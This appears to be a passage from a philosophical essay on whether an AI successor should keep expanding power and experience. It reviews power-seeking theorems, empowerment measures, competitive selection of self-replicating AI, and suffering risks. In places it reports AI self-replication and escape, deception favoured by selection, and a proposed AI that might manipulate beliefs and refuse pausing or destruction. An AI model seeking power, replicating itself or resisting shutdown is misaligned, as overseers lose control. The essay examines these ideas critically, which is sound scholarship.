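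In a simple example, the agent can go left, to a single state in which it is permanently switched off, or right, to a choice of three other states. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states, each representing a different goal. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so most of these goals favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if one branch contains a copy of everything in another, then for any choice of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

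In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most ways of rewarding an agent for its average result, even though most of these look nothing like the game's real score. Turner and Tadepalli later showed, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), that similar results hold for a wide range of decision-making methods, including ones that aren't perfectly optimal.

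None of this proves that agents will hoard resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. Their formula gives some reason to doubt the conjecture, since going from 3 states to 100 raises power from 0.75 to 0.99, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.01. An agent with the kind of goals the formula assumes would gain very little by conquering a galaxy. A paperclip maximiser would gain a lot, but only because it always wants more of the same thing.

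### What the critics show

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He finds that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her rich. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would delay her.

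Over a series of choices, though, Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep her desires and to prefer acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

Gallow denies that preferring more later choices amounts to preferring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to prefer it. She also would not necessarily want to get rid of humans, since other agents tend to force more decisions on her.

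Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out a different gap in the argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So showing that power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If the goal is to have milk delivered, a billion extra computers might make delivery very slightly more likely, and whether that counts as promoting the goal depends on the account.

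Thorstad's best objection to the theorem replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so we could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One natural answer is that a clever agent would see that the states are all much alike. But then, just as the number of settings on a bicycle lock is a poor measure of freedom, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

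He also points out that designers don't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't mean a decent person is decent by luck. His evidence that AIs will be similarly decent is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no for sensible moral reasons, but a good answer to a hypothetical question shows little about what an AI would do with real power.

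These objections reduce the worry that nearly every AI would try to take over, but they do much less to defend the expansion criterion. If an agent that delivers milk wouldn't expand its powers, then expansion distinguishes between agents, but it still counts the paperclip maximiser as a good one. The charge against the criterion requires only that some worthless goals lead to expansion, not that most do.

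### Empowerment

We might hope to avoid this problem by measuring power without any goals at all. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later states, as the agent's own sensors register them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the formula as

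empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *O*)

*A* is a sequence of actions, *O* is what the agent observes immediately afterwards, and *I* is the information, in bits, that *O* gives about *A*. The maximum is over all the ways, *p*(*a*), of choosing actions at random.

If an agent can reach any of eight rooms without error, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions identify the room it chose. If the rooms form a ring and the agent slips into the next room half the time, its empowerment falls to 2 bits, because it can still aim at four alternate rooms without their possible outcomes overlapping. If it can't tell the rooms apart, its empowerment is zero, because, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains, the measure combines influence over the world with the ability to perceive that influence.

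Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of reachable states doubles, so its only limit is physical. Like path entropy, it doesn't measure what the options are worth, so eight careers and eight settings of a lock both score 3 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". A successor could raise its score just by adding sensors that detect smaller movements of dust.

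*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* also defines plasticity, the opposite of empowerment, as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and finds a tension between the two. This tension matters for the expansion of values, because an agent that comes to value something new, like Callard's music student, has usually been changed by something outside it. A successor that cared only about its influence over the world might be less open to such changes.

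### Competition favours whatever spreads

Even if most AIs had no interest in expansion, the few that did might end up with nearly everything. Suppose two kinds of AI start in equal numbers. The first kind spends all its resources on making copies and doubles every year. The second spends a tenth of its resources on music and grows by 90 per cent a year. After 60 years the second kind makes up about 4 per cent of the population, and after 120 years about 0.2 per cent. The percentages fall in the same way if there is room for only a fixed number of AIs.

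"The Future of Human Evolution" (Bostrom, 2004) describes how a civilisation could keep improving its technology long after competition had eliminated everyone able to enjoy it. The art, humour, games and love that humans enjoy may have helped our ancestors to survive or attract mates, but they might not help uploaded minds to compete, and consciousness might not either. Bostrom thought the remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making power strong enough to limit competition everywhere.

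*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how competition might affect the settlement of space. Colonies send "seeds" to other stars, and whoever arrives first keeps the star. Suppose each colony can send a thousand seeds and one in 500 survives the journey, so each colony starts two more on average. Some colonists could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send seeds further and lose more on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until frontier colonies each start only one new colony on average and have nothing to spare, so a colony that kept some of its resources for music would fall behind.

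Anyone left far behind the frontier would hurry to catch up with it. So Hanson expected few colonists in the interior and large amounts of unused resources. Colonists in this future would keep acquiring stars without doing much with them.

The result depends on nobody enforcing property rights in unsettled stars. Hanson (2008) later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Selection also needs many generations to have this effect, and *Space races* points out that colonists who travelled very long distances in each jump would go through only a few. A civilisation that wanted good lives could also spread at full speed first and create those lives later, behind the frontier. But this works only if its colonies still want good lives by then, and a civilisation whose values kept changing, as the expansion criterion recommends,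 could not rely on that.

Selection could start much sooner on Earth. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as they do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AIs copy themselves in open environments, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. They argue that such selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

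Breeding may not be safe either. Farmers mostly select for traits that don't affect their control over an animal, but AI companies select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways around it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An evolving system can also do harm without intelligence, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates dogs. An AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that humans need, because both use the same ones.

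The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that this overstates how close we are to such a regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in computers to do so without permission. They admit that evolution has not yet produced this behavior. They also argue that when society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That is too strong, since experts might consider collapse a possible outcome of some precautions too. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, more practically suggest testing whether a system can evolve before deciding how strictly to control it.

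The institute's main recommendation is that humans keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction. By definition, humans could not keep this safeguard in place after handing over to a successor that determined the future. The successor would have to apply a similar rule to its own descendants, giving up some new kinds of mind to protect the rest.

### Expanding the powers of others

Defenders of expansion can reasonably reply that a worthy successor should expand the powers of many beings and not just its own. A paperclip maximiser would help others only when that led to more paperclips.

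Several researchers have built simple agents of this kind. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one to maximise the number of states another agent could reach, so that it would, for example, open doors for others. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that maximised a human's empowerment were helpful and agents that minimised it were hostile.

Helping several agents at once is harder. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula doesn't extend directly to agents that interact. For example, either of two people could open or close a door if the other left it alone, so each has one bit of control. But they can't both get their way if one wants it open and the other wants it shut.

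Empowerment also doesn't account for what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the formula contains no goal. A paralysed patient who could produce a thousand different patterns of blinks would have about 10 bits of empowerment, even if nobody was there to respond.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham therefore measure power by people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they propose an AI that manages human power directly instead of maximising some other reward. From simple cases and an experiment in a small simulated world, they conclude that such an AI might be safer and still very useful. For example, it would tend to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

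*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a related paper, sets out the calculation. The AI estimates how well each person could attain each possible goal, combines these estimates into a figure for that person's power, and then combines the figures across people and times. Which society ranks higher can depend on how the AI combines them. Suppose one society has a ruler with 9 units of power and a subject with none, and another has two people with 4 units each. If we add the units, the first society scores higher, 9 to 8. If we add the square roots of each person's units, the second scores higher, 4 to 3. So even this approach needs a view about equality that the idea of expansion doesn't supply.

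Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that, as side effects, their AI might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let them pause or destroy it, or increase the inequality in power between humans and AI systems. They say it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase humanity's total power. But someone who thinks people should be able to refuse such help would object to these effects even if total power rose.

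### Consciousness and domination

A successor also has to know whose powers to expand. If any system with a goal counts, a paperclip maximiser could meet the criterion by building a trillion mining robots, giving each a slightly different target and expanding all their powers. To exclude this, the criterion must count only valuers, for whom more power can be good. If only conscious beings can be valuers, as many people think, the criterion needs consciousness as a fixed requirement. Faggella's potentia already includes consciousness, but the measures of power and empowerment do not.

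Requiring consciousness does not rule out conquerors, because a conscious conqueror could keep gaining new powers as long as it had new peoples to rule. Requiring it to expand the powers of others rules out the crudest conquerors, but not a kind master. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with an indulgent master might have more options than a poor free man and still be a slave. Similarly, an AI that gave people many options but could withdraw them at any time would score well on a measure of human power while still dominating them.

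So the criterion needs both a rule against domination and a requirement that the successor be conscious. If humanity died out by accident and an unconscious machine then filled the empty galaxy with ever more elaborate factories, the machine would satisfy the rule against domination even though nothing it did would matter to anyone.

The strictest rule against domination might forbid succession altogether, because an intelligence that determined the future of life could presumably interfere with anyone in it. A weaker rule could require the successor to gain its position with people's consent and to accept limits on its power that it could not remove by itself. The successor could still lead, but it would share control of the future with whoever enforced the limits.

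With these additions, a successor could no longer qualify just by accumulating resources. The additions are goods we have settled on in advance, so the result mixes the two standards, allowing expansion within fixed limits. Those limits concern who gains power and how they use it over others, so a successor could respect them and still create free, conscious beings who were miserable.

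## Wider experience and the possibility of more suffering

A successor could cause widespread suffering without meaning to, because a new way of experiencing things is usually also a new way to suffer. The minds that enjoy field music can sense magnetic fields, so a solar storm might cause them agony of a kind no earlier being could have felt. A wider range of experience will tend to include new and worse suffering unless something prevents it.

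### A model of widening extremes

Suppose we rate the typical welfare of each kind of mind from −1, for a terrible life, to 1, for a wonderful one. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad. Suppose also that a successor creates *N* kinds of mind without considering how they will feel, so each kind is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The *N* kinds then divide the scale, which is 2 units long, into *N* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The worst kind is on average one gap above the bottom:

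expected worst = −1 + 2 ÷ (*N* + 1) = −(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* + 1)

The expected best is the same number without the minus sign.

| Kinds of mind | Expected worst | Expected best | Chance that some kind is below −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 9 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 99 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 99% |

The expected average stays at 0 however many kinds there are, so someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to want more or fewer. Someone who judged a civilisation by its worst-off members would oppose expansion, while someone who judged by the best lives would welcome it.

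The results are worse if bad states can be more intense than good ones. Suppose bad kinds are still as numerous as good ones, but the bottom of the scale is −3. With nine kinds, the expected worst falls to about −2.4 while the expected best stays at about 0.8, and the average welfare of a new kind falls from 0 to −0.5. The arithmetic is the same if suffering is no more intense than happiness but counts three times as much. If each unit of suffering counts as much as *w* units of happiness, a new kind is worth (1 − *w*) ÷ 4 on average, which is negative whenever *w* is more than 1.

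The last column of the table matters most to people who think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. If lives below −0.9 are that bad, a successor with 99 kinds of mind will almost certainly have created suffering that nothing else it does can outweigh.

A successor that cared about its minds would take precautions when creating them, but the model describes what happens when nobody does. It also assumes that the scale extends equally far in both directions, which is controversial.

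### Whether pleasure and pain are symmetrical

Carl Shulman discussed this symmetry in a 2012 blog post, "Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?" He imagined one machine that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule and another that produces as much pain as possible, and by default he expected the two amounts to be equal. He granted that a deadly injury may be more painful than an orgasm is pleasurable. But an animal loses many more descendants by dying than it gains by mating once, so evolution could explain the difference. He saw no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures.

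Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody knows what the units are. To say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce, we would first need to know how much pride equals one unit of fear. He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. A machine might use 100 joules to produce one pleasure of strength 100 or a hundred pleasures of strength 1, and the total would be the same. So a pleasure machine and a pain machine could produce equal totals even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. A pain machine might also be easier to invent, even if it was no more efficient once running.

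In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding says Shulman doesn't justify assuming symmetry. Vinding takes seriously the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when nothing disturbs us. On that view, the scale would run from −1 to 0, and a new kind of mind could at best avoid suffering. Most people who have fallen in love would probably say it was better than being undisturbed, but Vinding cites a meditator who had experienced many kinds of intense bliss and still denied that pleasure is a positive good.

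Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are not symmetrical ends of one scale. This evidence is about animals, and designed minds could work differently, but it would be rash to assume that they do when building a great many new kinds of mind.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He describes the evolution of animals as a first explosion of suffering and wants to prevent a second one in machines. People could lift the ban early or extend it, depending on what they learned about suffering.

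He proposes four conditions that a being must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a pain as its own.
3. Some of its states feel bad, in that it wants them to end.
4. It doesn't experience its model of itself as a model, much as someone looking through a clean window doesn't notice the glass. It therefore can't distance itself from the pain.

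If Metzinger is right that each of the four conditions is necessary for suffering, engineers could prevent it by blocking any one of them. For example, a robot might register fire damage to its arm and move away without feeling that the damage was happening to *it*. Metzinger doesn't claim that a being that meets all four conditions must suffer.

Companies might have a reason not to do this. A machine that suffered when it failed, and couldn't switch the suffering off, would have a powerful motive to learn in every kind of task. Metzinger expects such suffering to become commercially attractive if it makes machines learn faster.

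*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument for a moratorium unsound and blames a category error. It presents him as arguing that conscious machines would cause an explosion of "human-like" suffering. But Metzinger says that machines might suffer in ways humans can't imagine or even detect, and that there may still be no conscious machines centuries from now. His argument requires only that the possible harm is vast and irreversible and that nobody can yet estimate how likely it is, so it doesn't depend on a prediction.

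A better objection is that the ban could also prevent a great deal of happiness. Metzinger anticipates this and answers it by assuming that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, but many people who want a successor would dispute that assumption. He also admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

Faggella's worthy successor has to be conscious, so nobody could deliberately build one under the ban. An unconscious successor would be permitted, but it would be worthless by his standard.

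### Suffering on an astronomical scale

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor are concerned with how large the future could be. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause cosmically significant amounts of suffering. They give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. The happy beings would outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one, but there would still be far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

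A successor could cause more suffering without being cruel. If it were indifferent to suffering, it would accept any amount for the slightest benefit to its goals, for instance by running worker robots that felt pain or simulating the history of Earth in detail. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls such suffering incidental. He also considers suffering that powerful beings inflict on purpose, and natural suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. Althaus and Gloor point out that a ruthless faction might extort concessions from a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering minds.

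Each route to such a disaster may be unlikely, but any one of them would be enough. With ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, so the calculation shows only that we can't dismiss the danger just because each route is unlikely.

Althaus and Gloor still expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, mainly because a few unlikely futures would contain vast amounts of happiness. Whether such a gamble is worth taking depends on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 10 to 1, the gamble is worth taking for someone who requires 3 to 1 but not for someone who requires 100 to 1.

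Althaus and Gloor also argue that minds created by accident are more likely to be bad than good, because people's values are complicated and only a few arrangements of matter would satisfy them. In the model, most new kinds would then fall below 0. But this argument depends partly on how we weigh happiness against suffering. Althaus and Gloor think many people would care little about a few seconds of intense happiness that belonged to no one's life. If we still count a few seconds of isolated agony as very bad, accidents will look worse than if we treated the two experiences alike.

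### Pearce's gradients of bliss

David Pearce wants to expand experience only toward greater happiness. *The Hedonistic Imperative*, his 1995 online manifesto, calls for ending suffering throughout the living world and replacing it with life based on "gradients of bliss". He rates happiness on a scale from −10 to +10. A woman whose moods ranged from +6 to +9 would never suffer, but a fall to +6 could still warn her that something was wrong.

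In *David Pearce*, on the EA Forum, Pearce says he doesn't want uniform, maximum bliss and thinks his project is compatible with many different values. One person could be blissfully interested in astronomy and another in chess. New kinds of value could keep appearing, as long as nobody had to suffer for them.

According to Faggella, Pearce argued in the September 2026 interview that pleasure and pain reveal the world's built-in measure of disvalue, and that ending suffering is humanity's overriding duty. The two also discussed reprogramming predators. William King would have objected that a world of harmless lions lacked real lions, but Pearce would presumably consider that a minor loss.

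If Pearce is right that digital minds are impossible, a digital successor couldn't suffer. But we would need to be very sure that he is right. If there were a 1 per cent chance that digital minds would be conscious, and a successor built a trillion of them, the expected number of conscious minds would be 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive today.

Pearce calls himself a lexical negative utilitarian, according to *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025). A lexical negative utilitarian prefers whichever of two outcomes contains less suffering, and compares their happiness only if the suffering is equal.

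Faggella evidently disagrees. He lists his own essay, "Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go", with the interview. As the title suggests, ending suffering isn't enough for someone who wants life to keep gaining new powers. Ending suffering doesn't even require life to exist, since an empty universe contains no suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar point, arguing that negative utilitarianism would oblige a ruler to destroy humanity if he could do it instantly and painlessly. Toby Ord writes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that introductory classes sometimes mention the theory as a rival to ordinary utilitarianism and then discard it.

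Pearce's version does slightly better, because it ranks a blissful universe above an empty one if neither contains suffering. But if there were even a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody in the blissful universe would suffer, the empty one would rank higher. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that measures against one danger, such as extinction or astronomical suffering, can make another more likely. A lexical view always resolves such conflicts in favour of less suffering, however much else is lost.

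People can reject this view and still agree with Pearce that new kinds of mind shouldn't suffer. The expansion criterion could include that concern in at least three ways.

### Expanding only good experience

We could require a successor to expand only good experience. In the model, every new kind of experience would then fall between 0 and 1. With nine kinds, the expected worst would be 0.1 and the expected best 0.9, so the successor would avoid misery and still have very good experiences.

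But the successor would have to know beforehand which minds would be happy. Suppose half of all proposed kinds would suffer, and a test catches 99 per cent of these while passing all the happy ones. About ten in every thousand approved kinds would still suffer. The test would probably get worse as minds became stranger, because everything we know about suffering comes from humans and other animals.

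Blocking one of Metzinger's four conditions could be more reliable, because it would prevent suffering by design. It might also prevent some good things. Many people think grief is part of love, and a mind that could never feel bad perhaps couldn't grieve. Pearce could answer that such a mind might miss a dead friend and be less happy for it without feeling bad, but it is hard to say whether that would be grief.

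In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to achieve it. If the aim were to produce as much bliss as possible, humans would be an inefficient way to do so. Pearce denies that his own view would oblige a superintelligence to convert everything into maximum utility. The requirement is much safer if it limits which minds a successor may create, without obliging it to create as many happy ones as it can or to replace anyone who already exists.

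Even so, we would have decided in advance that experience should feel good. The successor could discover new things to be happy about, but it couldn't decide that happiness was unimportant.

### Consent and the freedom to leave

We could instead let beings judge their own lives, by requiring that they consent to those lives or can leave them. Mountaineers and ascetics could then accept pain for something they care about, which a strict rule against bad experience would forbid.

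Nobody can consent to being created, though. Metzinger distinguishes risks that people take voluntarily from risks they impose on future machines that might not accept those risks. A successor could ask its new minds afterwards whether they approved, but it could also have designed them to say yes. In one of Douglas Adams's novels, a restaurant serves an animal bred to want to be eaten. The animal recommends parts of itself to the diners, but one of them, Arthur Dent, is still appalled.

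The freedom to leave seems better because it depends on what minds do rather than what they say, but for a mind with nowhere else to go, leaving means dying. Metzinger argues that humans have an "existence bias" that makes them almost always choose to go on living, even when it isn't in their interest. A mind with the same bias might stay through nearly anything, so its staying would be poor evidence that its life was good. A mind as simple as a mouse's couldn't understand that it was free to leave.

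Vinding raises a problem that exists even within a single life. Someone in agony may declare that nothing could ever make up for it, and a year later be glad to have lived. If we accept the later judgement, we override the person who was suffering. But if people can end their lives at once, some will die who would later have been glad to be alive.

Requiring consent or the freedom to leave also makes one value permanent, namely that beings should direct their own lives. A successor that came to value obedience more than self-direction would still have to let them leave.

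### A floor under welfare

A successor could also be free to create any kind of mind whose welfare stayed above some minimum. If that minimum is −0.2, the expected worst of nine kinds is −0.08 and the expected best is 0.88. As the successor adds more kinds, the worst gets closer to −0.2 but never goes below it.

We would have to decide whether the floor applies to whole lives or to each moment. If it applied only to whole lives, a mind could spend one year at −1 and 99 years at 0.5, for an average of 0.485. Anyone who thinks no one should have to endure such a year needs a floor for each moment. But setting that floor at 0 would forbid even a toothache, so it should probably be somewhat lower.

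A minimum standard requires less agreement than a plan for the best possible future. People who disagree about whether knowledge or friendship matters more can still agree that nobody should be tortured. Althaus and Gloor compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and think it could be easier to avoid very bad outcomes.

The floor could be hard to maintain if successors have rivals. Vinding suggests that very intense suffering may have helped animals survive and could also help minds in a competitive future. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examines how good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. A successor that refused to drive its workers with pain might lose to one that did, just as AIs that spend a tenth of their resources on music lose to AIs that only copy themselves.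 Somebody would therefore need enough power to enforce the floor on everyone, which again raises the problem of who controls the enforcer.

Under this floor, people couldn't give up the aim of freedom from severe suffering, but they could revise the floor's level and how they measured welfare as they learned more, much as Metzinger wants people to revise his ban.

### Whether a fixed limit defeats the criterion

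Each of these changes settles in advance something a successor must respect. This defeats any version of the expansion criterion that rules out settling any goods in advance. A defender of that version would have to accept a successor that came to prize agony and created ever more kinds of it.

But the criterion makes continued expansion necessary for a successor to be worthy, not sufficient. We can therefore add another requirement without contradiction, just as the law can require drivers to be both licensed and sober.

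We can test whether someone who adds a floor still cares about expansion by asking them to compare two successors that both keep every being at 0.5 or above. One has ten kinds of mind and will never have more, and the other keeps adding new kinds. Someone who thinks only the second is worthy still holds the expansion criterion, while someone who finds both equally worthy has replaced it with a fixed-goods criterion.

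The requirements can also conflict. Suppose a successor has created every kind of mind that can live above the floor, and any new kind would suffer terribly. It could then keep meeting the expansion criterion only by creating minds that live below the floor. It would be perverse to call the successor unworthy for stopping. A defender should therefore give the floor priority and require expansion only while it is possible without severe suffering.

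How much this limits the criterion depends on how high the floor is. In the model, a floor of −0.2 excludes 40 per cent of possible kinds of mind and still allows many new ones. A floor of 0.9 excludes 95 per cent, and the successor's main task would then be to make everyone extremely happy.
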